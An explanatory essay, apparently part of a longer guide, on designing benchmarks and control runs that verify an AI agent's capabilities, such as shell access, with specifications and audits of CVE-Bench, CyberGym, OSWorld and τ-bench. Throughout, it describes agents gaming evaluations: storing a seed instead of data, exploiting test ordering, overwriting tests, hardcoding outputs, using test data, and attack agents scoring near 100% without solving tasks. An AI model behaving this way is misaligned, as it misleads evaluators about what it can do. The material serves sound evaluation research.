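An instruction such as "use only the shell for this task" doesn't reliably close a remaining route to the answer. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, draws on safety engineering to argue that a warning is weaker than a barrier, and that telling an agent to stay out of a system is different from removing its credentials. In a test of shell access, the instruction adds a condition that the evaluator hasn't checked, because a pass shows that the assistant has a shell only if the assistant also obeys instructions about its tools. An assistant without a shell might well use its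 other tools in an effort to help.

### Copying and computing

Security testers have faced a version of this problem with websites. *Command injection* is a flaw in which a website passes a visitor's text to the operating system as a command. *Commix* (Stasinopoulos, Ntantogian and Xenakis, 2018) presents a scanner for such flaws and distinguishes two kinds of injection. In a results-based injection, the website's response includes the command's output. In a blind injection it doesn't, so the tester has to find indirect signs that the command ran.

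Even a visible result can mislead, because many web pages repeat what a visitor typed, for example in the message "No results for…". If a scanner requests a command that prints a random word, and the word appears in the response, the website may have run the command or only repeated the request. A scanner can tell which happened by asking for a value that the server has to compute, such as the sum of two random numbers. The request contains the two numbers but not their sum, so a page that only repeats the request will not contain the right answer.

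The Commix paper states in its abstract that the tool eliminates false positives, but in its introduction it states only that the tool minimises them. Both statements rest on the developers' own experiments.

A test that uses a fresh, random nonce can still fail to show that an AI system has a shell. Suppose an evaluator asks, "Run `echo` followed by this 128-bit value and tell me what it prints." An assistant without a shell can pass almost every time by copying the value from the question. The 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of guessing the nonce applies only to a system that hasn't seen it.

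The scanner's remedy doesn't transfer directly to language models, however, because a web page that repeats text won't add up the numbers in it, but a language model often can, without any tool. A harder calculation, such as a hash, excludes more models, but the designer has to guess what models can't work out for themselves and revisit that guess with every new model. A secret on the target machine is safer because the model lacks one of the inputs and can't supply it by reasoning better.

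Computed answers can cause false failures of their own. `echo` normally adds an invisible line break to the text it prints, which completely changes the hash, so an assistant with a working shell can fail because of one character. The evaluator can prevent this by specifying the exact command or accepting both hashes. The harness may also block the command that calculates the hash, just as ZeroClaw's default settings once blocked `date`. That failure would show that the assistant can't run every program on the machine, but not that it lacks a shell.

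### Predictable test data

In a test of storage, the program is supposed to return a saved copy, and computing the value is the shortcut. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its values in a predictable way, so the program kept only a seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark asked for it.

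The database was supposed to return a copy of whatever a client had saved, but it was possible to compute the values instead. The rule "computed, not copied" therefore works for testing a shell but not a database. More generally, the answer must depend on the operation that the claim is about. A database test therefore needs values that no short rule can regenerate. A million random values of 1,000 bytes each contain a gigabyte of information, and no program can reliably return all of them after storing much less than that. The exception is values generated from a short seed, because a program could store the seed instead.

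Krentsel and colleagues trace the false pass to two faults. The first, which they call a *requirement gap*, is that the written requirements did not include the need for the store to preserve arbitrary values. The second, which they call a *model gap*, is that the benchmark's values were predictable, while real clients' values need not be. They recommend fixing both, and point out that fixing one would not fix the other.

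That is right about the documents, but the second repair, making the values unpredictable, matters more for the test itself. It would have made the agent's shortcut fail even if nobody had written down the missing requirement, whereas the shortcut would still have passed if the requirement had been written down and the values had stayed predictable. The authors admit that it hadn't occurred to them to state that a store must store what clients supply. Random data can enforce some requirements that no one thought to list, but not all of them. For example, a test can only check that values survive a crash if it includes a crash.

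Benchmark designers use fixed seeds so that every system receives the same data and the benchmark can regenerate the data without storing it. They can keep both advantages if they hide the seed from the system under test and use a generator whose later output can't be predicted from its earlier output. They can publish the seed once testing is over. Krentsel et al. and Lorica also recommend withholding some test cases while an agent revises its work, since each score it receives can reveal more about the data.

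Random values don't protect a test if their arrangement reveals the answer. In Shao and colleagues' causal-discovery probe, the data always listed causes before their effects. The hard part of causal discovery is finding the direction of each link, because two variables can vary together in much the same way whichever is the cause. The agent's method considered only earlier variables as possible causes of later ones, which settled every direction in advance and reduced the task to ordinary regression.

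New data from the same program would not have helped, because the variables would still have been listed with causes before effects. Shuffling the variables fixes this. Ten variables can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so if only one order puts every cause before its effects, a shuffled list will almost never match it. Shao and colleagues constructed this probe to show how such a fault works, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. It does suggest that reviewers would have trouble spotting it, because researchers in this field often make structural assumptions and the agent's code would look like another of these. Reviewers would also need to know how the data had been generated.

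A shell test can have the same weakness. Suppose the evaluator installs sixteen programs, only one of which prints a valid code, and asks which one it is. If the setup script always installs the working program last, an assistant can identify it from the dates in a file listing without running anything. The evaluator should randomise both the installation order and the code, and ask for the code itself, since even a blind guess among sixteen names is right one time in sixteen.

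### Chained steps

A designer can also make each step of a task depend on the result of the previous one. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test agents that operate a web browser. Its benchmark has 420 tasks on 108 real websites. An average task involves seven complex actions, such as setting a range with a slider, and four acts of visual perception, such as reading a chart.

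A language model generated the tasks from a prompt with two relevant rules. Removing any website should break the task (the "Skip Test"), and any information that passes from one site to another must come from the run itself, not from the wording of the task. In one of the prompt's examples, the agent has to find five artworks on Greek mythology currently on display at the Getty Museum, then find a video about each figure they depict. It can't know which figures to search for until it has found the artworks. Human reviewers checked 600 proposals for this kind of dependency and for a realistic purpose, and 512 passed. Xu and colleagues argue that, because of these dependencies, skipping an early operation leaves every later step without the information it needs.

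The complete task they give as an example doesn't fully support this. A user writing a science-fiction script asks for five films from IMDb, then for reviews of those films, related novels, academic papers and video essays. The task itself gives the search terms for the papers, "AI ethics" and "machine consciousness", so an agent can do that step without looking up any films. The other steps need the films' names. But the user wants classic films about artificial intelligence or dystopia with ratings above 7.5, and a model could probably name five from memory. It would still have to look up their ratings and links, but it could go on to the reviews and videos without using IMDb's filters.

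The benchmark also checks actions only indirectly, because its grader examines the agent's final reply and the web pages it cites, not the agent's clicks. For the academic papers, one criterion is that the agent sorted the results by number of citations. The reply can show that the papers have enough citations, but an agent that found the same papers through a search engine could give the same titles, numbers and links. Xu and colleagues maintain that guesses, plain searches and direct links fail because cited pages must support every required claim. This should catch invented answers, but a page supports a true claim no matter how the agent found the page. They also had annotators carry out each task in a live browser and confirm that there was no reliable shortcut. This is stronger evidence, though it covers only the shortcuts the annotators thought of.

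Their check of the grader supports the same conclusion. A human and the automatic grader judged the same 100 replies and agreed on 96. In all four disagreements, the automatic grader passed a reply that the human rejected. The automatic grader passed only 17 replies, so the human rejected almost a quarter of its passes. The sample is small, but the 96% agreement makes a pass look more reliable than it was.

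Chaining steps can work if each link meets the same requirements as a good final answer. A system can skip a step by obtaining the value that step would have produced, so adding steps elsewhere doesn't protect it from being skipped. A film title is a poor link because it is neither fresh nor hard to guess. In a shell test, the first command could print a 128-bit value that the second command needs as input, so an assistant that skipped the first command would have nothing to enter. Random links still don't exclude an adjacent capability that can perform every step. For example, a file-reading tool can follow ten links as easily as one if each value is stored in another file.

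Longer chains also cause more false failures. If a system performs each operation correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete all eleven operations in an average CAP task about 57% of the time. The people who attempted the CAP tasks fully succeeded in 10% of them. Xu and colleagues examined the failures and found that people could do the individual steps but typically missed one requirement in a long task. They therefore consider partial completion more informative than full success, and report separate scores for actions and perception. An evaluator who wants to establish a single capability, such as shell access, will usually learn more from two steps joined by a random link than from ten steps joined by natural ones.

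## Checking the effect in the environment

When an assistant replies only with text, the evaluator has to infer how it got the answer, even if the answer is well chosen. But commands also have effects outside the conversation, such as creating files, starting processes and sending messages, and an evaluator can check for these directly. If the assistant replies "Done" to a request to create a file, the evaluator can look for the file on the disk instead of relying on the reply.

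A side effect is better evidence than a reply only if the assistant has no easier way to produce the effect, or the record of it, than by using the intended capability. The evaluator therefore needs to know who keeps the record, whether the assistant can write to it, and what else could produce the same record.

### Files, processes and messages

The simplest test is to ask the assistant to create a file with a random name. The file system records that the file exists, who owns it and when it last changed. But the assistant can alter this record, because the record is the file itself, and a file's owner can usually set its modification time to any date. A harness that has a file-writing tool but no shell can also pass. The evaluator could instead ask for something that such tools don't usually make, such as a symbolic link (an entry that points to another file), but a Python tool on the same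 machine could still make one.

The evaluator also has to confirm that the file didn't exist before the run. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues calls for clearing away whatever earlier tasks left behind. It also has three rules for graders that compare the state of an environment with a target state. The target should cover every state that a successful run could produce. The grader should check what ought to stay the same as well as what ought to change, which would catch an assistant that created the right file but overwrote others. The target should be complex enough that a trivial change won't reach it. A target that is just an empty file called `test` breaks the last rule, and so does one that matches the unchanged environment, since an agent that does nothing will pass.

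A process record is more direct evidence that a command ran, because running a command normally starts a process. On Linux, the kernel (the core of the operating system) can log each program that starts, along with its arguments, its user and the process that started it. An ordinary user can't alter this log. If the assistant works inside a container, the evaluator can keep the log on the machine that runs the container, where even an administrator inside the container normally can't reach it.

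The shell's own history is a poor substitute for the kernel's log, because it is a text file in the user's home folder and a file-writing tool can add a line that reads `date`. The kernel's log can include failed attempts, marked as failures, so a grader that searches only for a program's name may count a program that never started. Tools other than the shell and Python can also start processes. For example, the search tool in a coding harness may run a program such as `grep` in the background. A grader can often tell which tool started a program by tracing its parent processes, because a command from the shell tool descends from the process that runs that tool.

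A network message leaves its record on a server that the evaluator runs. The evaluator puts a nonce on the target machine and asks the assistant to send it to the server. The assistant can't edit the server's log, but any request adds an entry, including one from a web-browsing tool. If the evaluator puts the complete address in the question, a chat application may fetch it to show a link preview before the model has done anything. Keeping the nonce on the target machine prevents this. Checking the sender's address excludes tools that run elsewhere, but not a second tool on the same machine. The test also wrongly fails an assistant whose shell works but has no outbound access, which is the default in OpenAI's hosted container.

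### CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. Its grader checks for one of several specified effects, such as a site that no longer responds, rather than relying on the agent's report. The design is sensible, but Zhu and colleagues found that two of the benchmark's checks passed agents that had not produced the effect.

One check tested for timed injections, in which an attacker makes a website's database pause and learns something from the delay. The grader counted a success if the database log contained a `SLEEP` clause, which is the instruction to pause. But a clause can appear in a query without running, so an agent could pass by including the word anywhere in a query. The team found that the check overestimated performance by 32.5%.

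The log was accurate and nobody had tampered with it, but the grader treated evidence of an attempt as evidence of an effect. A `SLEEP` clause in the log proves only that the database received that text, just as a `shell_call` proves only that a model requested a command. The effect of a timed injection is a delay, so the grader needed evidence that the database had paused.

Zhu and colleagues put this fault under their rule that the target should cover every successful state, though it fits there slightly oddly because that rule mainly prevents false failures. A more direct rule would be to accept only a record that could not exist unless the effect had occurred.

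The other check dealt with attacks that make a web application send a request to a server it should never contact. The grader counted a success if anything contacted that server. This time the effect was real, but the agents were on the same Docker network as the server and could contact it themselves. After the team made the server refuse these direct requests, the agents' success rates fell by 10%. (This figure and the 32.5% should not be added together, since the paper gives the whole reduction in overestimation as 33%.)

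The team noticed the fault because agents passed the check for this attack so consistently in mock runs that the results seemed implausible. An agent might well contact the server just to see whether it was running, and that alone would have passed the check.

The two faults need different repairs. The grader has to check a different record for the timed injection. It checked the right record for the outbound request, but that record didn't prove the intended capability until the team closed the direct path to the server. The grader could also have checked which machine each request came from.

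Some newer cyber tests are designed to keep the agent from directly reaching the programs that listen for effects. In *Ulysses* (2026), these programs and the target application run on a separate machine. The agent can reach the application and the checker, but not the listeners' ports. The checks also use randomly generated values, or "flags".

*PACEbench* (2025) puts a freshly generated flag in a file or database entry and requires the agent to submit it, partly to stop agents from inventing a success. But the flag doesn't show how the agent obtained it. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), people therefore read the runs and reject any flag that an agent got by accessing the environment directly or by using a command-running feature the target already had. Some programs let users run commands by design, so an agent can use them to fetch a file without exploiting any flaw.

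### Checks that the score ignores

A correct check protects a result only if the score depends on it. Shao and colleagues describe a run of WildClawBench, a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, in which an agent had to summarise a book chapter. The agent read the chapter and stopped, and its submission was empty. The harness's validity check correctly marked the submission invalid, but the harness still awarded full marks.

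Shao and colleagues measure such errors with what they call the Mislead gap,

*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>,

where the first term is the score that the fault made possible and the second is the score for the same task without the fault. For the empty summary, *G* was 1.00, the highest of the five gaps they measured. They classify the agent's engagement with the fault as "none", because it had merely stopped working. The repair is to score a submission only after it has passed the validity check.

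SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept the tests that checked agents' work in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password. It could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible but did not show that any agent had done it.

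Graders can also miss real effects. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its graders checked for results in particular elements of live web pages. The sites later changed, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered a leading agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points.

### Comparing a vulnerable program with a repaired one

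A program can contain many flaws, and a crash doesn't show which of them caused it. Cyber benchmarks therefore often run an agent's input on two versions of the program, one with the flaw and one in which the developers have repaired it. CyberGym does this for 1,507 tasks from open-source projects. In its main setting, the agent receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. In the notation of *CyberFactory* (2026), slightly simplified, an input *x* passes if

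crash(vulnerable, *x*) ∧ ¬crash(repaired, *x*).

An input that crashes both versions fails, because the repair made no difference to it.

A second run, on the repaired version of the software, can change the result considerably. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) audited a published set of 102 automated reproductions of known flaws and reached a verdict on 30 cases that had produced a sign of success. In 20 of them, the same sign also appeared on the repaired version. One script crashed the encryption library OpenSSL with a call that would crash any version, and a comment in the script reads "simulate vulnerability". Another script printed its success message whatever happened.

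Some of the 20 cases may reflect a faulty comparison, because in several of them the software archive behind the "repaired" version did not contain the repair. All the cases come from one benchmark, and Chen calls the results exploratory. The audit also found false failures. In one case, the attack worked, but the grader marked it as a failure because an expected marker file never appeared.

The repaired program also has to work normally. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) uses the comparison to check repairs written by an AI system, and warns that an attack may stop working only because the patch broke the program. It therefore removes the patch and requires the attack to succeed again. This shows that the patch stopped the attack, but a patch that broke the program would pass too. Someone still has to confirm that the patched program handles ordinary input.

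A similar problem arises when the repaired version hangs. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examined one CyberGym run in which the grader counted a timeout as "no crash", so a repaired program that never finished could help an input pass. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) ran each input several times on both versions when building its tasks, and labelled timeouts separately.

Even when both versions work, the comparison shows only that the input triggers something that changed between them, and the newer version may contain several repairs. In one CyberGym task, the intended flaw was in the part of the text-layout library HarfBuzz that reads one kind of font table. The agent's input triggered a different flaw, in the code for another font format. The input passed because the repaired version also happened to include a fix for that flaw.

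Ding and Wu looked for such cases in a complete run by the model GLM-5.3. Of its 1,286 passes, they judged that 89 had triggered some other flaw and that 10 lacked enough evidence to tell. Counting these 99 as failures lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Poor task materials, such as a description that pointed to the wrong flaw, caused some of the errors, but not all. Of the 1,052 passes on tasks whose materials seemed consistent, 39 still triggered the wrong flaw.

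These numbers are estimates. A language model made most of the difficult judgements, and Ding and Wu say that the verdicts need independent validation. They also accepted an input without further review if its crash report matched the reference report on certain features. Different flaws can cause crashes in the same place, so the method may have missed some wrong hits. In 217 tasks, the audit judged that the "repaired" version still contained part or all of the intended flaw, so a correct input could crash both versions and fail the comparison.

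Other benchmarks also collect evidence of how the agent achieved the effect. *PoC-Gym* (2026) records which code runs during an attack on a Java program, and separately reports whether execution reached the known location of the flaw. This would catch many inputs that trigger a flaw elsewhere, although a program can run the faulty code without triggering the flaw. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a second AI agent reviews the whole run and judges whether the first agent used the intended vulnerability or an easier one. This can cover methods that no fixed check anticipates, but the result then depends on the judge's accuracy.

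### Signed records of tool use

All these checks assume the record is genuine. Evaluators who run the harness themselves can keep their own logs, but those who assess somebody else's product may have to accept a trace from the company that wants it to pass. Several projects in 2025 and 2026 proposed signing such records so that a reader can detect a forgery.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the harness issues a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The harness signs these with an HMAC, a code that nobody can compute without a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen.

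Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The system caught 94.2% of the invented tool calls. A simple lookup ought to catch every receipt number that doesn't exist, so the 5.8% it missed are hard to explain. Basu also states that the signature protects the number of results a tool returned, but the formula for the signature leaves that number out. An auditor should therefore recount the results from the output.

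Receipts of this kind guard against invented output, but they don't show whether a call had its intended effect. If OpenAI's sample code for developers issued them, it would sign a valid receipt for a shell call whose output was "Shell is not available." Basu acknowledges that a tool that returns wrong data still gets a valid receipt. Whoever holds the key, including the company that runs the harness, can sign anything.

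A genuine receipt can also come from the wrong run. To prevent this, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, hash together an answer's exact words, the source it relies on and the ordered steps of the run. Their system detected 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions they tried, such as attaching an answer to another run's record. It detected 99.2% of answers moved from elsewhere, compared with 22.7% for a citation and a separate log that shared a run number. In a shell test, the shared hash would make it hard to pair a new answer with the trace of an earlier success.

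The scheme assumes that the harness and its logger record events accurately. It also doesn't show that the evidence supports the answer. Hu and colleagues tested that separately, and their basic word-matching rule accepted all 16 claims they had designed to fool it.

Missing entries are a more serious problem for an evaluator. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log in which nobody can change, delete or reorder an entry undetected, but its design goals explicitly exclude completeness, so an event that never reaches the recorder leaves no trace. An auditor confirming that a payment happened can accept this, but an evaluator often needs to know that something did not happen. For example, a log may contain a genuine shell call but lack the file-reading call that supplied the answer.

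Who signs the record also matters. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that most monitoring tools collect their logs from the agent or the company that runs it, the parties being examined. Under Figuera's Sello protocol, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The agent and its operator can't forge the receipt because they never hold the service's key.

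In the network test of shell access, the evaluator's own server already plays this role, so a signature would add little. A signature would help if the server belonged to someone else, but the receipt would show only that the service received a request, not which of the assistant's tools sent it. Most shell commands, including `date`, contact no outside service and would produce no receipt. A service could also collude with the operator, and a search of the public log could miss some receipts. According to Figuera's May 2026 draft, no service had adopted the protocol.

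### A specification for shell access

The specification below combines a network message with a process record. It assumes that the evaluator controls the machine where the assistant's tools run. The evaluator writes the program `/opt/mark` for the test.

| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this version of the harness, with its default settings, the model can use the shell tool to start a program in the test container as an ordinary user. |
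| Set-up | The evaluator creates a new container and installs `/opt/mark`, which ordinary users can run but not read. The program contains a random 128-bit secret *s*. When someone runs it with a challenge *c*, it sends *c* and SHA-256(*s* followed by *c*) to a collector, a small logging program on the host. The host also logs every program start in the container. |
| Instruction | "Use your shell to run `/opt/mark` once with this argument", followed by *c*, a 128-bit nonce. |
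| Expected effect | Within two minutes, the collector receives *c* with the correct hash. The process log shows that `/opt/mark` started successfully with the same *c*, as an ordinary user, and that its chain of parent processes leads back to the shell tool. |
| Where the evaluator checks | The grading script runs on the host, reads both logs there and ignores the assistant's reply. |
| What invalidates the result | The value *c* appears in either log before the instruction; one log contains the event and the other doesn't; either log has a gap; the assistant has administrator rights; or someone other than the assistant runs the program with *c*. |

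The collector counts a message only if it contains the correct hash, which requires *s*. It can therefore accept messages from any tool, unlike the outbound server in CVE-Bench. Such a message also shows that the program got far enough to do its work, which a record of its start alone would not show.

The message can't show which tool started the program, so the evaluator also needs the process log. If the program's parent processes trace back to a Python tool or a scheduled job, the assistant started it without the shell tool, and the run is not evidence for this claim. Some harnesses may run the shell tool and the Python tool from the same process. The evaluator then can't tell them apart in the log and has to remove the Python tool or broaden the claim.

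If both logs were working and neither contains *c*, the assistant has failed the test. It may still have a shell, though. The harness may allow only listed commands, as ZeroClaw does, or the assistant may decline to run an unfamiliar program.

Evaluators of a hosted product usually can't follow this specification, because they can't install a program with restricted permissions or read the host's process log. They may be able to upload a program, but the assistant could then probably read *s* from the file and compute the hash with another tool. If the product also blocks outbound connections, evaluators have to take the result from the assistant's reply.

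## Control runs: does the test still pass when the capability is removed?

A specification can contain a fault that its author missed, such as the open path to the target server in CVE-Bench. Control runs find these faults by running the test under conditions where the evaluator already knows the right result, and checking whether the grader gives that result. Pfungst ran this kind of control when he put large blinders on Hans, because a horse that could add would have kept answering correctly when he couldn't see the questioner.

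Five runs cover most of what can go wrong. In the order an evaluator would do them, they use:

1. a reference solution, which must pass;
2. an agent that does nothing, which must fail;
3. the system under test with only the intended capability switched off, which must fail;
4. the system with each adjacent capability switched off in turn, which must still pass;
5. an agent with instructions to pass without doing the task, which must fail.

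The reference solution and the idle agent need no AI model and usually take minutes to run. They also help the evaluator avoid misreading the other runs. For example, if even a correct solution fails, an assistant without a shell will fail too, so its failure isn't evidence that the test requires a shell.

### A solution that must pass

Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers supply an automatic "oracle solver", a program that completes the task correctly. If the solver fails, the fault lies in the task, the environment or the grader. Shao and colleagues describe an AutoLab task in which inconsistent sections of a configuration file could force a score of zero whatever the agent did, a fault that one run of a correct solution would have exposed.

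For a shell test, the reference solution should be a script that replaces the model and sends the harness the tool call a competent model would send. A person typing the command inside the container would bypass the harness's shell tool and its permissions, which the claim also covers. With ZeroClaw's old default settings, the script would have exposed the block on `date` before the evaluator tested any model.

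A reference solution can share the mistakes of the person who wrote the grader. In a 2025 review of OSWorld, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a task that involves finding the "medium" price in a table. The grader's stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch calculated 25.27. A reference run that submits the stored answer will pass and leave the error in place. Another task is to find rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", and its grader also requires the time to be noon on both days, which isn't in the instructions. Someone who had read the grader would know to enter noon, so the reference solution should come from a person who has seen only the instructions. Epoch estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, and adds that many benchmarks are no better.

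### An agent that must fail

τ-bench is the best-known benchmark to fail the opposite control, which tests an agent that gives only empty responses. The benchmark's grader accepted silence as a correct refusal of an impossible request, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. When Zhu and colleagues ran an empty-response agent on the airline tasks, it passed 38% of them. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed 35%.

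That 35% is almost impossible to interpret by itself. The GPT-4o agent could have completed anywhere from none to more than half of the 62% of tasks that an empty response fails, depending on how many of its passes were among the 38% that an empty response also passes. The evaluator can find out by comparing the two agents task by task, but not from the totals.

A quick repair is to report the score separately for the 62% of tasks that the empty agent fails. But this leaves out the refusal tasks, and an airline wants to know whether an agent will refuse an improper refund. It would be better to require evidence that the agent refused for the right reason, such as a record that it looked up the ticket. The 38% figure comes from the version that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025. For a later version, rerunning the empty agent is safer than assuming that the flaw remains or has been fixed.

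OSWorld handles impossible tasks more carefully. According to Epoch AI, about 8% of OSWorld's 361 tasks are impossible by design, and the model has to state that the task is infeasible. A silent agent shouldn't pass these, but one that replied "infeasible" to everything should still pass about 29 tasks. Several kinds of idle agent are therefore worth running: one that stays silent, one that gives the same reply every time, one that guesses at random, and one that lists every possible answer. The last is on the checklist by Zhu and colleagues because some graders pass any reply that contains the right answer. The highest score among these agents is the benchmark's floor, and only the part of a real agent's score above that floor is evidence of skill.

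### Switching off the intended capability

The central control checks whether a system without the capability fails the test. The evaluator switches off only that capability and keeps the model, the instruction and every other tool the same. If the system still passes, passing the test does not show that a system has the capability. Leaving everything else on makes the control strict, because a system that can't pass with all the other tools available is unlikely to pass with fewer, although an extra tool can occasionally distract a model.

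An evaluator can switch off a shell in at least three ways: remove the tool and its description, keep the description but have every call return an error, or keep the description but have every call report success and return nothing. Removing the description changes the model's instructions, and the model may give up at once when it would otherwise have looked for another way. Returning an error keeps the instructions identical, so it better isolates the effect of losing the shell. A false report of success is the hardest condition for a grader that accepts plausible text, since Sethi and colleagues found that models invent far more answers when a tool reports success. An evaluator with time for only two conditions should probably choose the removal and the error, and add the false success if the grader reads the assistant's reply.

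The evaluator then has to check that the capability is off by having the reference script send its tool call again, which must now fail. Epoch AI's review shows why this check is necessary. Models that take OSWorld control an Ubuntu computer with a simulated mouse and keyboard, and some harnesses add a tool that runs code directly. Epoch saw models without that tool download Python packages anyway, including Claude Sonnet 4, which installed two packages for handling spreadsheets and tables. A model that can click and type can usually open a terminal.

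Designers of vision benchmarks use a simple form of this control, the *blind test*, in which they give the model the questions but not the images. They should compare its score with guessing, which gives about 25% on questions with four options. A higher score means that the model can get some answers from the wording, the options or general knowledge, such as the usual colour of a banana. They also need to tell the model to answer anyway, because otherwise it may reply that it can't see an image, and its score will understate how many questions it could have answered without one.

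Suppose a model scores 70% with the images and 45% without them. It needed the images for at least 25% of the questions, because it can answer at most 45% without them. It may have used the images for more than 25%, including on questions it could have answered without them. The blind test shows how much of the score fails to prove vision, but not how the model reached any particular answer.

### How much "computer use" needs a screen

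The same control for OSWorld would remove the graphical interface and leave the agent a terminal. After reading the tasks, Epoch AI estimated that about 15% need only a terminal, and that in about another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. One of these asks the agent to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a short script also works because the grader inspects only the finished file.

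One of the review's two authors classified every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Unless otherwise noted, the review's percentages count the cases on which the two agreed. These are careful judgements about what is possible, not results from running an agent without the interface. An agent run that way could score lower, because it may not find the script a reviewer had in mind, or higher, because it may find routes the reviewers missed. A task counted in the 30% may also still need the interface for something. In the spreadsheet task, the agent has to find out which file is open.

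The OSWorld team's official table now separates some of these conditions. The *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, Yutori's August 2026 copy of that table, has a section for models that work without code-running actions or the accessibility tree, a machine-readable description of the screen. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score in that section, 86.0% from a single run, while the best system on the full board has 90.2%. The 4.2-point difference does not measure what coding tools contribute, because the two systems also differ in other ways. Models in the restricted section may also still be typing commands into a terminal window, as Epoch observed with earlier models.

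### Switching off the adjacent capabilities

If the system passes without the intended capability, the evaluator needs to find out how it did so. Switching off the other capabilities one at a time can give a misleading answer. Suppose an assistant without a shell has to report the time, and it has both a timestamp in its instructions and a clock tool. If the evaluator removes either one, the assistant uses the other and still passes. Neither source then seems to matter, although the assistant needs one of them.

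A safer method is to switch the adjacent capabilities off one after another, leaving each off, until the assistant fails, then restore each one by itself. With five adjacent capabilities, this takes at most ten runs, while testing every combination takes 32. Restoring them individually finds each capability that is enough to pass the test alone, but it misses routes that need two tools together, such as a file-reading tool and a hash calculator on another machine. The evaluator should therefore also restore any pair that seems workable.

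The same switches can also turn off other tools while leaving the intended capability on. An assistant with a working shell should pass the shell test whichever other tool it loses. If it fails without web access, for example, the test also requires web access and will wrongly fail some assistants that have only a shell.

Evaluators cannot switch off what a model remembers from training. One AutoLab task asks for a sorting network for 16 inputs, a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps that puts any 16 values in order, with as few steps as possible. The benchmark's designers meant to test whether an agent could search for a solution. But a 60-step network is public knowledge, and the agent that Shao and colleagues examined wrote it out for full marks, with no sign of searching. Cutting off the web would not have helped if the model had learned the network in training. Of 53 runs that the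 team labelled by hand on Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research questions, three contained remembered solutions that the model produced without using any tool. When a model remembers the solution, the evaluator has to write a new task.

These comparisons work only if nothing else changes between runs. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to improve published scientific models. In a pilot on 12 tasks with the original code and data, they found severe gaming of the evaluation on five. Some agents used the test data to choose their models or hardcoded the outputs. In the main study, where the agents couldn't read the test data and a separate agent scored their work, the auditors flagged no runs.

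Withholding the test data very likely accounts for much of this improvement, but the study can't show how much. The main study used a different set of 25 tasks, and to make the benchmark reliable, Zhong and colleagues had also repaired the data splits, standardised the scripts and isolated the environments. Measuring the effect of the test data alone would require rerunning the original 12 tasks with only that data removed.

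### An agent that tries to pass without doing the task

An idle agent finds only the faults that reward doing nothing. To find others, the last control gives an agent the explicit goal of passing without doing the intended work. This control needs rules, because anyone who runs a benchmark on their own computer can write "100%" in the results file. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) required its attacking agent to use the benchmark's official entry point and a default or minimal agent set-up. The agent could rely only on information and actions that a model would have during a real evaluation.

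The same group at UC Berkeley had published an audit of eight agent benchmarks in April 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that their agent scored 100% on five of the eight and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. It also solved no tasks on the other two, but scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld. The OSWorld score is close to the 72% that human testers achieved in that benchmark's original study.

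In the later paper, Wang and colleagues used an automated tool on a different set of ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine, again without solving a task. AgentBench was the only one on which the tool could pass less than 90% of the tasks. This set also included OSWorld, so the April agent's 73% there was evidently a limit of that agent and not of the benchmark. A low score may mean only that the attacking agent failed to find a fault in the benchmark, although a high score proves that there is one.

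When a coding agent patched each benchmark against the attack that had worked, that attack almost always stopped working. But when the team let the tool attack the patched versions afresh, only four of the patches had cut the share of tasks it could pass by more than half. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each benchmark's design separated the agent from the grader, and say that benchmarks that mixed the two needed rebuilding rather than repair. On the four better-designed benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and on WebArena (a test of web navigation) and OSWorld it reached 0% within three rounds.

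An evaluator who repeats only the old attack will therefore overestimate how well the repair works. Even the 0% result is limited, because the team ran both the attacker and the repairer on Claude Code, and they may overlook the same things, so a person or a different model should make the final attempt.

These percentages show how much cheating the benchmarks allow, not how often ordinary agents cheat. A model with a high published score on one of the nine benchmarks may have solved every task it got credit for. But a system that solved nothing could have received the same score, so an evaluator has to look at the model's runs to tell the difference.

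### The five runs on the shell test

The table shows the controls for the time question and for the specification that uses `/opt/mark`, the program that reports a hash to the evaluator's collector. The entries are for an assistant whose instructions include the time. Each run needs a new challenge value, or the logs from one run could count towards the next.

| Control run | Time question | `/opt/mark` test | Likely fault if the `/opt/mark` result differs |
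|---|---|---|---|
| Script sends the correct shell command | Pass | Pass | The harness blocks the program, or the collector is not running |
| Agent returns an empty response | Fail | Fail | The grader counts an old event or a missing log as success |
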